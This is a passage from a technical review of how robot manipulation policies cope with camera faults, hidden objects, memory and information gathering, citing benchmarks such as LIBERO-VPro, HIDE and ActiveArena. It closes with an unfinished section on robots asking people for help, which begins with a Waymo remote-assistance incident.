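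### Inference or a memorised layout?

If a robot grasps a bowl that none of its cameras can see, it may have inferred the bowl's position from an earlier image or from the objects around it, or it may have reached for where the bowl stood in training. In the LIBERO benchmark, starting positions vary only slightly between episodes of the same task, so both methods give the same result. A tester has to move the bowl away from its training position to find out which one the robot used.

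In one *LIBERO-VPro* test, a different object stood in the target's usual place. The success rate fell to 22.3% for π0.5 and 4.3% for OpenVLA-OFT, another VLA, and there were many more trials in which the gripper touched only the wrong object. When the test was repeated on a real Franka arm, with the target moved a short way to the side, π0.5 went from 20 successes in 20 trials to one in 20 over two tasks.

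The same thing can happen when the target is in plain view. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) reports that π0, the predecessor of π0.5, always succeeded when a bowl was where it had been in training, but never when it was at six other positions 22 to 48 cm away. π0.5 succeeded in 90% of trials at two positions about 25 cm away, but in none at the two positions more than 40 cm away. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), researchers replaced a bottle of salad dressing with alphabet soup, and models told to pick up the dressing grasped the soup.

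One policy can use both methods. *RageVLA* (2026) describes a policy that receives a list of detected objects and their positions. When the researchers shuffled the positions, the policy followed the false ones and failed, so it was clearly using the list. Yet in familiar layouts it completed 96.5% of tasks without the list. High success without an input is therefore weak evidence that the robot inferred what the input would have shown.

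A robot may be able to keep working through a short camera fault by assuming that objects are in their usual positions. This is sensible in a factory where a part always lies in the same tray, but it becomes dangerous when the part has moved, because the robot cannot see the change without its camera.

### Training with views removed

The simplest remedy is to remove a camera's images from some training examples, as developers of driving perception systems do with cameras and lidar. Suh and colleagues trained versions of π0.5 with one camera's images blacked out in 20% of the examples and tested them on the Spatial tasks.

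| Fault | Ordinary training | With that camera black in 20% of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Scene camera black | 22.0% | 94.0% |
| Scene camera frozen | 2.7% | 53.0% |
| Wrist camera black | 20.7% | 73.3% |
| Wrist camera frozen | 0% | 30.0% |

The retrained policy did as well with a black scene picture as with working cameras. The wrist camera, proprioception and the instruction were therefore enough for these tasks, at least when the layout was familiar, but the ordinary policy had never learned to do the tasks with only those inputs. The training also helped with frozen pictures, even though it had not included any. After the same kind of training, GR00T completed 99.3% of the Spatial tasks with a black scene picture and 93.3% with a black wrist picture, but still none with a frozen wrist picture.

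The protection covers only the camera that was black in training. The version trained without the scene camera completed 14.3% of tasks when the wrist picture was black. The training also didn't always make the robot gentler. In a version without proprioception, training with a black wrist picture raised the share of time the robot spent touching other objects from 5.9% to 10.0% when that picture froze.

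Shikada and colleagues chose which input to remove by measuring the network's attention, the weight it gives to each input. Their method, targeted modality dropout, removes the most heavily weighted input from up to 60% of the training examples, and training also rewards an even spread of attention. The resulting policy succeeded in 15 of 30 attempts with all its images and in 15 of 30 with some missing. Another policy, trained with an input removed at random, succeeded in only 4 of 30 attempts even with all its images.

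That comparison doesn't prove that the choice of input made the difference, because the random version also lacked the term for even attention. The high removal rate may also have contributed to the harm, since Suh and colleagues removed pictures from 20% of examples without any targeting and did no such harm. With working cameras, the targeted policy never closed the zipper in five attempts, while the ordinary policy did so three times. Five attempts per task allow only rough comparisons, but the ordinary policy's fall from 14 successes to 2 is very unlikely to be chance.

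### Predicting the missing view

Jiang and colleagues combine this kind of training with prediction in a system called MINT. If the wrist camera cuts out, the software estimates how parts of the picture moved between the last two frames and continues that motion. If the third-person cameras cut out, a world model predicts their pictures from the robot's commanded movements. The world model also predicts the wrist picture, which the software can compare with the real one. If the two differ too much, or after 64 movements at most, the software stops using the prediction and marks the view as missing.

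For GR00T N1.5, MINT raised the MAIL-Bench score from 0.246 to 0.462. The score averages success with working cameras and the share of that success retained after each of the nine kinds of loss. With the training alone, the score was 0.438, so prediction added only 0.024. Prediction helped most when the third-person cameras failed early, raising the share retained from 40.5% to 50.4%.

π0.5 gained less, from 0.257 to 0.349, and part of the gain rests on very few scenes. When the wrist camera failed at the 45% point, the share retained rose from 21.9% to 27.4%. That whole difference comes from two scenes, in tasks that the original model had never completed.

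Predictions also get worse over time. *LIBERO-VPro* tested LingBot-VA, a model that generates future frames, by giving it one real picture and then only its own predictions. Its success rate fell from 97.0% to 53.8%, and from 98% to 22% on the longest tasks. This drop is a good reason for MINT's time limit.

### Imagining another viewpoint

Li and colleagues' network compensates for a blocked view by generating the picture that a wrist camera would probably deliver, based on the scene picture and the instruction. It then computes the robot's movements from both pictures. The network, which builds on UniVLA's world model, completed 65.1% of the *LIBERO-Occ* tasks, compared with 57.1% for UniVLA itself, the best existing model in the test. With a real wrist picture, the network completed 74.0%.

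An imagined picture contains no new measurement, so anything it adds to the scene picture comes from training, including knowledge of where things usually stand. That knowledge is mostly right in LIBERO but may be wrong in a real kitchen. The researchers warn that the imagined picture may be inaccurate when obstacles hide both the object and the destination.

*AWAM* (Geng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates a series of views along an imaginary camera path once, before the robot starts to move. Every model in the comparison also had a live wrist camera. AWAM completed 75.9% of the *LIBERO-Occ* tasks, compared with 74.0% for Li and colleagues' method and 70.0% for π0. The lead over Li and colleagues' method is small enough to be chance, but removing the imagined views lowered AWAM's score by 11.5 points. On the longest tasks, AWAM scored lower than another method (41.0% against 44.2%), probably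 because it never updates the imagined views after the robot has moved things.

### What simulated tabletop tasks cannot show

The simulated faults are simpler than real ones. One camera goes black or repeats the same picture while everything else keeps working, whereas real lenses get smeared and real connections cut in and out. In most of these tests, the objects also stand near their training positions, so the scores reflect both how well a model copes with the fault and how well it remembers the layout. *Mind-VLA* (2026) reports a harder test on a real robot, with the objects in random positions and an obstacle hiding about a quarter of the target. The model succeeded in 54% of trials.

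Few trials have used real robots, and their results differ. On a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl, Suh and colleagues' π0.5 policy succeeded in nine of ten trials when the scene camera's image was black and in five of ten when it was frozen. It failed every trial when the wrist camera's image was black or frozen. On the Franka arm in *LIBERO-VPro*, π0.5 succeeded in only one of 20 trials with a black scene image. Proprioception might explain some of this difference, since the WidowX policy failed all ten trials without it, but the robots, tasks and training also differed. The samples are also small, and nine successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

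The effect of a camera delay can depend on the task. When images from the Franka arm's scene camera arrived slightly late, π0.5's successes on a pick-and-place task fell from ten out of ten to two. The same delay made no difference when the robot only had to move a box across the table.

None of these simulations includes a person reaching into the workspace, and the success rates count only completed tasks. A robot that stopped safely when its wrist camera froze would therefore score zero, the same as one that kept moving and knocked everything off the table.

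## How does a robot lose its task goal when the evidence for it is out of view?

A robot can also fail when all its cameras work, because the current image may not show what the robot needs to know. Suppose a robot arm has put a block in one of two identical drawers and closed it, and now has to put a second block in the other drawer. Both drawers are shut, so the current image doesn't show which one the robot used. Its task goal depends on where it put the first block a minute ago.

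Two situations can look the same to a robot's sensors but need different actions, a problem roboticists call perceptual aliasing. Kaelbling and colleagues' office robot had this problem when it could not tell the fourth floor from the seventh. *Benchmarking and Enhancing Skill-Level Memory for Partially Observable Robotic Manipulation* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines a robot-arm task as dependent on hidden information if two histories can lead to almost the same observation but require different best actions. By this definition, a long task needs no memory if each picture shows what to do next, and a hidden object doesn't matter if it doesn't affect the next movement.

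### Two identical drawers

A memoryless policy chooses each action from the current observation alone. Suppose it picks the left drawer with probability q, and the first block is equally likely to be in either drawer. If the first block is on the left, the policy succeeds with probability 1 − q, and if it is on the right, with probability q. Overall, its chance of success is

½(1 − q) + ½q = ½

whatever the value of q. More training can't improve this. If the first block went into the left drawer in 70% of episodes, a policy that always chose the right drawer would succeed 70% of the time, but only until the habit changed. A policy that remembers one bit, left or right, can succeed every time.

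Opening a drawer to check is less useful if the robot can't remember what it found. If it opens the left drawer, finds the block and shuts the drawer again, the picture is the same as before. A policy that always reacts to that picture in the same way will keep opening the left drawer. A policy that picks at random will need two openings on average to find the empty drawer, compared with 1.5 for one that remembers. *RoboMemArena* (Lei, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes such loops in π0.5, the VLA from the camera-fault experiments. After π0.5 had opened a drawer, it could keep reopening the same one if the scene looked much as it had before.

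The robot could also leave the drawer it used open by a centimetre, so that the scene shows which one it was. A toy task in *Workspace Models* (2026) allows a similar method. An agent starts at position 0 and has to be at either −1 or +1 at a set time, but the goal is visible only once, at a random moment. If the agent moves towards the goal as soon as it appears, its position will keep showing which way to go. These methods fail if somebody shuts the drawer or something pushes the agent back.

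A robot may lose track of where its target object is, which of several acceptable goals it has chosen, or how much of the task it has done. These losses need different remedies. For example, if a robot has been told to press a button three times and doesn't know how many times it has pressed it, it can't get that number from the instruction or from remembering where objects are.

### A target that disappears among look-alikes

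Lee, Mo and Han (2026), in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, tested whether a robot can keep track of one particular object among similar ones. The user supplies about five photographs of the object, such as a cup. Software finds the best match in the camera image, tints it red and changes the instruction from "my cup" to "the red cup". A tracking network then keeps the tint on the cup between frames. The robot's vision-language-action model receives only the tinted images and the new instruction, so if the tint lands on the wrong cup, the robot will probably pick that one up.

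In simulation, the researchers hid the target completely for up to six pictures in a row. The table shows how often the tracker found the right object again and how often the robot completed its task.

| Pictures missed | Google robot: time hidden | Right object | Task done | WidowX arm: time hidden | Right object | Task done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 s | 99.8% | 62.7% | 0 s | 98.0% | 83.5% |
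| 1 | 1.3 s | 99.5% | 62.2% | 0.8 s | 97.5% | 83.0% |
| 2 | 2.7 s | 98.2% | 61.0% | 1.6 s | 96.5% | 82.0% |
| 3 | 4.0 s | 95.5% | 58.5% | 2.4 s | 94.0% | 79.5% |
| 4 | 5.3 s | 89.8% | 53.2% | 3.2 s | 88.5% | 74.2% |
| 5 | 6.7 s | 80.2% | 45.0% | 4.0 s | 79.0% | 65.0% |
| 6 | 8.0 s | 65.5% | 35.8% | 4.8 s | 64.0% | 52.5% |

The number of missed pictures seems to matter more than the time elapsed. After four seconds, the tracker found the right object 95.5% of the time on the Google robot, which had missed three pictures, and 79.0% of the time on the WidowX, which had missed five. When both robots had missed the same number of pictures, the tracker's accuracy on them never differed by more than two percentage points. The times in the table therefore shouldn't be applied to a robot that takes pictures at a different rate.

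Using several cameras can make the problem worse. The software tracks the target separately in each view, so after a partial occlusion the tint may be on the correct cup in the front camera's picture but on a different cup in the wrist camera's. Such contradictions accounted for 59% of the failures in a simulated test with three cameras and 51% of those on a real arm.

A tracker of this kind works only if the object comes back into view. In a shell game, a toy stays hidden under a cup while somebody swaps the cups, so the robot has to remember which cup covers the toy and follow that cup. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Memory VAM*, gave a policy a compressed record of the whole episode. On a real robot, the policy lifted the right cup in 75% of trials with the record and 5% without it. Lei and colleagues also tested a shell game, with ten trials per system. Their own memory system,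 PrediMem, succeeded five times, and π0.5 succeeded once.

### Wavering between goals

*Remember what you did?* (2026) presents CAMP, a policy with a memory of its own past actions. In one test on a real robot, the arm has to push a T-shaped block into each of three regions once, in any order. When the block lies between two regions, the picture fits demonstrations heading for either one. A memoryless policy chooses again each time it computes new movements. If both directions were equally likely each time, the probability of choosing the same one five times in a row would be only 1/16. In practice the picture starts to fit the closer region better, but the memoryless policies in this test still wavered between regions and never lined the block up with one.

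The other tasks were swapping two cans, wiping two identical plates with two different brushes, and finding which of three holes accepts a peg. Each policy learned from 100 demonstrations per task.

| Policy | Push into three regions | Swap cans | Wipe plates | Find the hole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT (no memory) | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 4/15 |
| Diffusion Policy (no memory) | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 5/15 |
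| π0.5 (no memory) | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/15 |
| MemoryVLA (memory) | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/10 | 0/15 |
| CAMP (memory) | 7/10 | 7/10 | 7/10 | 11/15 |

The wavering occurred only in the pushing task. With the cans, the policies stalled after the first two moves, and π0.5 kept wiping one plate and never switched to the second. In the peg task, ACT and Diffusion Policy succeeded only when their first guess was right, and 5 out of 15 is the average result of guessing among three holes.

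Ten trials are few, but the difference is too large to be chance. Seven successes in ten fit a true success rate between about 35% and 93%, while zero in ten fits a rate of at most 31%. The comparison with Diffusion Policy is the best evidence that memory made the difference, because CAMP generates movements in the same way. MemoryVLA's zeros are weak evidence about its memory, because it had no wrist camera and often grasped imprecisely.

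In simulation, CAMP's lead over Diffusion Policy grew as more information was missing from the picture. With one block and one goal, CAMP succeeded in 98% of trials and Diffusion Policy in 94%. With three regions, the figures were 94% and 56%. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 80 to 320 raised CAMP's success rate with three regions from 42% to 94%, while Diffusion Policy's varied between 26% and 56% without a trend. This fits the drawer calculation, because a policy can't learn to tell apart two situations that look the same by seeing more examples of them.

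### Losing count and losing one's place

HIDE, the benchmark from Shi and colleagues' study, has 15 simulated tasks in three groups, which require the robot to count repetitions, recall something it can no longer see, or track which steps it has completed. SEEK, the researchers' own system, combines six recent pictures, one older picture and a counter that goes up when the policy predicts that a stage has ended. The table gives the average share of tasks completed, with 25 trials per task.

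| Policy | Counting | Recall | Progress | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (no memory) | 5.6% | 24.8% | 12.8% | 14.4% |
| GR00T N1.7 (no memory) | 6.4% | 49.6% | 23.2% | 26.4% |
| SAM2Act (no memory) | 41.6% | 39.2% | 47.2% | 42.7% |
| SAM2Act+ (memory) | 46.4% | 46.4% | 60.8% | 51.2% |
| SEEK (memory) | 61.6% | 59.2% | 68.0% | 62.9% |

SEEK builds on SAM2Act, so its 20-point lead over SAM2Act is better evidence that memory helps than its much larger lead over π0.5. The benefit varies greatly between tasks. When the robot had to close an open drawer, press a button and then reopen the same drawer, SEEK succeeded every time and SAM2Act succeeded 52% of the time. But when the robot had to weigh a pepper and then move it to the other container, SEEK succeeded in only 24% of trials, compared with 96% for GR00T N1.7, which has no memory.

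Some of the counting scores may not reflect an ability to count. RVT, another policy without memory, completed 68% of the button-pressing trials, although the required number of presses varied from one to five. The simulation counts a trial as successful once the robot has pressed the button the right number of times and raised its arm. If the trial ends there, a policy that keeps pressing can pass at any count. In a test on a real robot, Shi and colleagues also required the robot to stop without an extra press. In that test, SEEK succeeded in 76% of trials, SAM2Act+ in 32% and π0.5 in none.

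Even a robot with memory can struggle to repeat an action many times and stop at the right count. In simulation, one version of Jiang and colleagues' system put a bowl on a plate three times in 90% of trials, five times in 35% and seven times in none. If the only problem were an equal risk of fumbling each repetition, the success rate would have been about 84% for five and 78% for seven, so this version probably lost count. A second version, built on a different video model, succeeded in 65%, 55% and 35% of trials, which is no faster a decline than repeated fumbles would predict. On the real robot, however, the second version picked up a toy three times in every trial but five times in only 40%.

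RoboMemArena shows how much of the failure is due to memory. Of the 151 subtasks in its 26 long simulated tasks, 104 depend on earlier events. In PrediMem, a planning model stores selected images and chooses the next subtask for a second model to carry out. For comparison, the researchers ran an oracle that uses ground truth.

| System | Moving objects between identical containers | Hidden objects | Counting | Sequence | All |
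|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (no memory) | 20.0% | 12.7% | 14.3% | 60.0% | 21.5% |
| MemER (stored pictures) | 20.0% | 16.4% | 27.1% | 65.0% | 27.3% |
| PrediMem (stored pictures) | 22.5% | 27.3% | 45.7% | 72.5% | 38.5% |
| Oracle | 32.5% | 33.6% | 51.4% | 85.0% | 46.1% |

The oracle still failed more than half the tasks, presumably because the robot dropped things or missed its grasp. Better memory could therefore raise PrediMem's score by only about 8 points unless the robot's movements also improved. But PrediMem does depend on its stored pictures. Without them, its success with hidden objects fell from 27.3% to 6.4%, and its overall score fell to 17.7%, below π0.5's.

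### Why more history can make a robot worse

Giving the policy past images as well as the current one could supply the missing evidence, but most of these policies learn by imitating demonstrations, and several groups found that such policies did worse with past images than with the current image alone. *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) lists six such reports and the names researchers have given the problem: "copycat", "inertia" and "causal confusion".

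*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this problem with a car at a red light. Suppose the driver in a demonstration brakes for the first 200 frames and accelerates for the remaining 100. A policy that repeats the driver's previous action is right in 299 of the 300 frames, or 99.7% of the time. But when the policy drives the car itself, it never starts moving, because its previous action was always to brake. The policy can learn this shortcut even if its input doesn't include past actions, since two successive pictures show whether the car was moving. With only one picture, it would have to learn to respond to the light.

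Wen and colleagues tested this on six simulated bodies, including a walker and a humanoid, by training policies to imitate an expert using the last two observations. For all six, the imitator's next action was easier to predict from its previous nine actions than the expert's was. For the humanoid, the prediction error was about a fortieth of the expert's. More predictable imitators tended to perform worse, and some of the simulated cheetahs never started to move.

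Engineers normally check for overfitting by holding back some demonstrations and testing how well the policy predicts them. Policies that use a history do better on this test than policies without one. The test misses the fault, which appears only when the policy controls the robot and its own mistakes become part of the history.

Wen and colleagues trace the wider idea to de Haan and colleagues (2019), who described how imitators attribute an expert's actions to the wrong cues. To address this, Wen and colleagues train a second network to recover the previous action from the policy's internal features, and train the policy to prevent it from doing so. The policy is allowed to keep information that the previous action shares with the next one, because it needs that information to choose well. Chuang, Yang and colleagues (2022) instead changed the network's design in *Resolving Copycat Problems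 in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction*, and report better results than earlier remedies in simulated driving and body control.

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) dispute how serious the problem still is in their reply, *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*. They trained almost 200 policies with different history lengths and amounts of data. In one task, a robot has to push a block to the centre, move away, and then push the block back to the side it came from. Policies with a long history did better than those with a short one when trained on the usual amount of data, but worse when trained on half as much, even though the task requires memory.

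The long-history policies also failed because they had not learned to push well from so few examples, which is a different cause from the one the copycat explanation suggests. They had kept the information, since those that managed to push the block back at all usually pushed it to the correct side. When the robot grasped a brick instead of pushing a block, half the data was enough. Network design also mattered, and one common design failed badly with long histories, which may explain some of the earlier pessimism.

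Wen and colleagues tested simple networks on continuous body movements, while Agarwal and colleagues tested diffusion policies, which output movements in chunks, on single tasks with at most 92 past observations. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has rigorously established how far causal confusion affects diffusion policies. Their results are good evidence that adding history need not make a policy worse, given enough demonstrations. But they don't show that a driving policy would respond to the light, because setting off is one rare change in a long run of identical actions.

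### Learning from someone who knows more

Imitation can also go wrong because the demonstrator knew something that the robot can't sense. Suppose a person hides a cup in one of two closed drawers and then steers the robot arm straight to the correct drawer in every demonstration. A robot trained on these demonstrations can't tell which drawer holds the cup, so it picks the wrong one about half the time.

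Memory can make this worse. In the demonstrations, the cup was on the left every time the arm went left. A policy that remembers its own movements may therefore treat having gone left as proof that the cup is there, even though the robot chose at random and the chance is still 50%. If the drawer is empty, no demonstration shows what to do next, and the arm may close its gripper on nothing and move to the table as if it were holding the cup.

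One remedy is to let the robot act and have the expert prescribe the right action in each situation it gets into. With the drawers, this would teach the robot to try the other drawer after finding the first empty, but not to read a label on the drawer, because an expert who already knows where the cup is has no reason to read it. It may be better to have demonstrators work only with what the robot can sense, or to include the search in the demonstrations. HIDE seems to include the search, since its demonstrations of finding an item in a three-drawer cabinet have 9, 16 or 23 key positions, which fits opening one, two or three drawers in turn.

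There is less experimental evidence on this problem than on copying. Agarwal and colleagues found one possible case in the brick task. Policies with a short history rarely finished the task, even when returning the brick to either side counted as success. The researchers attribute this to how well the policy could observe the hidden state of the expert that produced the demonstrations.

### What should a robot keep?

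The simplest memory is a window of recent images, but it loses anything older. The system in *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* (2026) stores the full history and retrieves the most relevant parts. It also trains on questions and answers about the video to reduce misleading associations. *DRAM* (2026) instead adds a fixed-size memory to an existing policy, so computing requirements don't grow with the length of the task. In *MEMBOT*, Noronha and Liang (2025) train a network to maintain a running estimate of the situation when data is missing. When they removed half of the observations at random, it kept 65% to 80% of its best performance, while policies without such an estimate kept 10% to 30%.

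Each design has its own weak point. Some of those in this table are inferred from how the memory works rather than from a reported test.

| What the robot keeps | Example | Where it is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| All recent pictures | Agarwal and colleagues | Events before the window, or difficult movements with few demonstrations |
| Selected pictures | Lei and colleagues | An important moment that the planner did not select |
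| Everything, with a search | *Memory Retrieval in Visuomotor Policies for Long-Horizon Robot Control* | Long tasks, because searching takes longer as the history grows |
| A summary of past actions | *Remember what you did?* | Very long tasks, or sights that did not affect the robot's movements |
| A count of completed stages | Shi and colleagues | One missed stage, which makes every later count wrong |
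| A compressed record of the episode | Jiang and colleagues | High counts, and rising cost in long episodes |

SEEK retrieves the older picture that looks most like the current one, which can mislead it when pictures from different stages look alike. After the second of three button presses, the closest match could just as well be the picture taken after the first, so SEEK also needs the counter to track the stage. But a counter that registers each stage correctly 95% of the time will get through five stages without an error only 77% of the time.

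The results also differ on what is worth storing. CAMP learns to summarise its past actions, which works well when the robot has to remember what it has tried. In SEEK, storing pictures gave a 62.9% success rate, while storing the arm's positions gave 42.5%, below the 46.7% with a memory length of zero. Differences between the tasks probably explain most of this. A record of arm positions can show that the robot lifted a block, but not what was underneath.

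A more accurate memory of past movements doesn't always help a robot complete its task. CAMP's memory network first learns to reconstruct the robot's past movements. When the researchers then froze the network, the policy pushed the block into all three regions in 80% of simulated trials. Success rose to 94% when they let the network keep adapting to the task, although its reconstructions became much less accurate. CAMP also reduces its memory to one of 128 codes before using it. Without that step, success fell to 60%, because the policy started to recognise individual demonstrations instead of the stage the task had reached.

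## When should a system look again, ask for help or stop?

A better memory can't supply information that a robot has never sensed. If a cup could be in either of two closed drawers and the robot has opened neither, it can open one to check, ask a person, or give up the task. Checking takes time, asking interrupts someone, and giving up leaves the task undone, so the system has to work out whether more information is worth the delay or interruption.

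### What is a look worth?

The standard example is the tiger problem, which Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman adapted from an older puzzle in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994). A player faces two doors, with a tiger behind one and a reward behind the other, and can either open a door or listen for the tiger. In the version Kaelbling and colleagues published in 1998, the player gains 10 points for finding the reward, loses 100 for opening the tiger's door and loses 1 for each time they listen. The player hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time.

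With no information, opening a door averages (10 − 100)/2 = −45 points. After one sound from the left, the chance that the tiger is there is 85%, so opening the right-hand door averages 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. A further sound from the left raises the chance to

0.85² / (0.85² + 0.15²) ≈ 97%

and the average payoff to +6.7. A sound from the right would instead cancel the earlier one and put the chance back at 50%. What counts is therefore how far one side is ahead. The table shows what happens if the player listens until one side has a given lead and then opens the other door.

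| Lead | Chance of being right | Average payoff from opening | Average number of listens | Payoff after paying for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | −45 | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | −6.5 | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 97.0% | +6.7 | 2.7 | +4.0 |
| 3 | 99.5% | +9.4 | 4.2 | +5.2 |
| 4 | 99.9% | +9.9 | 5.7 | +4.2 |

In a single round, the player should wait for a lead of three before opening a door. In the 1998 version, the game restarts after each door and later rewards count for less. Waiting therefore loses more reward, and the best policy is to open at a lead of two. If listening is only 65% accurate, the player needs a lead of five. A poor sensor can therefore justify more looks, as long as the penalty for each is small.

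Arora, Choudhury and Scherer (2018), in *Hindsight is Only 50/50*, define the expected value of information as the average value of the best choice after an observation, minus the value of the best choice before it. If the player has to open a door next, listening once is worth 38.5 points, the difference between −45 and −6.5, and deducts only 1 point. They also prove that this value is never negative, because the player can always ignore the observation, so looking is a mistake only when the penalty for it exceeds the value of the information.

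### Planners that never pay for information

Finding the best policy for a large problem takes far too much computing, so engineers use shortcuts. One of the best known is QMDP, for which Littman, Cassandra and Kaelbling (1995), in *Learning Policies for Partially Observable Environments*, is the usual reference. It assumes that the planner is uncertain now but will know the true state after its next action. It picks the action a with the highest

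Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

where b(s) is the current probability of state s, and Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a there if the planner could always read off the state.

In one round of the tiger problem, opening a door at even odds still scores −45. Listening scores −1 + 10 = 9, because the planner assumes that it will then know where the tiger is and open the safe door. The planner therefore listens, but only because that is the highest-scoring way to pass a turn. If the rules also let the player wait without losing a point, waiting would score 10. The planner would then wait forever, because it would get no new information and would repeat the same calculation every turn.

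QMDP assigns no value to the information an action reveals, because it assumes the true state will be known after the next action anyway. Such planners can still choose to listen in the tiger problem with its original payoffs, contrary to what Arora and colleagues say, but their drone example is more convincing. The drone has to reach a car hidden in one of nine squares. An ordinary move uses 1 unit of its budget, and climbing uses 2 but shows where the car is. A planner that expects to know the car's location after any move has no reason to spend the extra unit on climbing, so it picks a direction and may run out of budget.

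The QMDP shortcut is still used because many systems gather information without taking extra actions to get it. Arora and colleagues note that planners of this kind work quite well when the actions that earn rewards also supply the information the planner needs. *Improving Automated Driving through POMDP Planning with Human Internal States* (Sunberg and Kochenderfer, 2020) tested a simulated car that had to make three quick lane changes on a freeway without knowing how the other drivers would behave. QMDP did as well as a fuller planner in some conditions and worse in others. A car on a freeway learns about other drivers by driving near them, but at a blind corner it may have to creep forward to see, and QMDP assigns no extra value to moving for a better view.

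Planners that model future observations can still look too rarely when they are short of time. Many simulate possible futures at random and mostly try the actions that have brought the highest rewards so far. *Increasing the Value of Information During Planning in Uncertain Environments* (2024) points out that gathering information delays the reward, so these planners tend to try it less. In the tiger problem, listening looks bad in any simulated future where the player then opens the wrong door, and the planner has to try the right sequence of actions often enough to find out that listening helps.

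### Robots that search for themselves

Learned robot policies usually search because the demonstrations they imitate include searching, not because they calculate the value of another look. *ActiveArena* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works on 35 simulated tasks in which the first picture never contains enough information to choose the right action. A two-armed robot stands at the centre of a semicircular table and has to turn its torso and tilt its head to find things, because the policy receives only the head camera's picture. In one task, the robot picks up a can, turns it to read the production date, and sorts it by whether it has expired. In another, it counts the colours among scattered blocks and presses the button with that number.

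Each policy learned from 100 demonstrations per task. It then attempted each task 50 times in scenes like those in training and 50 times in scenes with different backgrounds, different lighting and more clutter.

| Policy | Familiar scenes | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 (no memory) | 16.9% | 1.7% |
| MemER (stored pictures) | 35.3% | 23.4% |
| ActiveArena-OFT | 63.0% | 47.6% |
| The same without memory | 27.4% | 6.1% |
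| The same with a fixed view | 0.3% | 0.2% |

The last row mainly confirms that the tasks can't be done without looking around. The row above it is more informative. Li and colleagues found that the policy without memory couldn't track which areas it had explored or plan where to search next. Such a robot may recheck a place, much as π0.5 kept reopening the same drawer in Lei and colleagues' tests.

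The policy's success also depended on when it saved pictures and what it saved with them. The best version saved a picture after every chunk of movements and kept up to 12. When the policy saved one only when it predicted that a new stage of the task had begun, success in new scenes fell to 16.0%, probably because a wrong prediction could leave out the one view it needed. Removing the joint readings lowered success to 16.9%. Without them, nothing records which way the robot was facing when it took a picture, so the picture is less useful.

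Li and colleagues also sorted the failures by whether the robot had seen the relevant objects. In familiar scenes, 21% of π0.5's failed attempts never brought all of them into view. For ActiveArena-OFT the figure was 2%, and in 92% of its failures every relevant object was in the final picture. They conclude that the remaining problem is mostly how the robot uses the evidence. That's fair for tasks that only require finding things, but an object counts as visible once 40% of its outline is in clear view, so a can would count even if the robot never turned it round to read the date. On the five tasks that require handling an object to reveal the answer, the best policy succeeded only 32% of the time, and the breakdown can't show how many of those failures happened because the robot didn't look.

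In eight tasks, a real robot had to open containers or move things aside to find an object, then put it in a basket. Over 20 trials of each task, ActiveArena-OFT succeeded in 56% of trials and π0.5 in 24%. The hardest task reported was finding an XL T-shirt, where ActiveArena-OFT succeeded in 40% of trials and π0.5 in none.

### Grasp, look again or give up

A search also needs a stopping rule. In *Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability*, Koh, Dinesh and colleagues (2026) built a robot that fetches an object based on a description, which may include whether the object is inside or outside a container. For each object it has found, inside or outside a container, the robot keeps a probability that the object is the target. It also keeps one probability that the target is somewhere it hasn't yet found and another that the target is absent.

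After each picture, the robot can move its camera to the right, move it closer and higher, or uncover the container. A planner considers up to three such steps ahead and weighs them against ending the search now. The robot may grasp only if exactly one plausible object and location fit the instruction and the arm can reach the object safely. It may defer, meaning that it ends the search without grasping, only if it has no unused way to look or if absence is the only plausible explanation left. Deferring therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the robot has concluded the target is absent.

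In one simulated run, the probability that a certain object in the container was the target started at 29%. It rose to 80% after the view from the right and to over 99.9% after the closer view. The robot then grasped the object.

In 25 simulated episodes, the robot succeeded 19 times, compared with 12 for the best of four rival methods. It succeeded in all 5 episodes where the target was in plain view and all 5 where it was absent. It succeeded in 3 out of 5 episodes in each of the other conditions, where something partly hid the target, where the target was in a covered container, and where similar objects made the description ambiguous. The rivals were simplified versions adapted to this robot, and with so few episodes, the gap between the true success rates could be much smaller.

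The tests also give little evidence that calculating the value of a look helped. One variant succeeded 21 times even though its planner predicted the same pictures whatever the truth was, and so calculated that a look could never change its beliefs. The robot probably looked around anyway because the rules did not let it defer while it still had a view to try. Removing the strict test for grasping changed nothing either, perhaps because the test was in fact loose, treating any explanation with a probability above about 6% as plausible. Removing the option to defer had a clear effect: the robot then failed every time the target was absent.

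On a real arm, the robot succeeded in all five trials in each of four ordinary situations. The researchers then had the software report a failed action although nothing was physically wrong. When it reported a failed grasp, the robot recovered in all five trials. When it reported a failed camera movement, the robot gave up in all five, even though the target was there to be found. This is probably because the robot is allowed to use each way of looking only once per episode, so it couldn't try the movement again. Such a rule prevents endless searching, but it treats a failed camera movement much like a look that found nothing.

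A related weakness of the belief calculation is that a picture without the target never makes "absent" more likely relative to "not found yet", however clear the view. A clear view that shows nothing is strong evidence that the object is absent, as with the pedestrian beside the van, but this robot doesn't use that evidence, so more looking can't lead it to conclude that the object is missing.

### Asking a person

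On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus, asked a remote worker about it, got a wrong answer and drove past. According to School Bus Fleet, the bus was on the other side of an undivided road with two lanes each way, in clear weather. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) adds that the bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, and that the Waymo was the first vehicle to stop.

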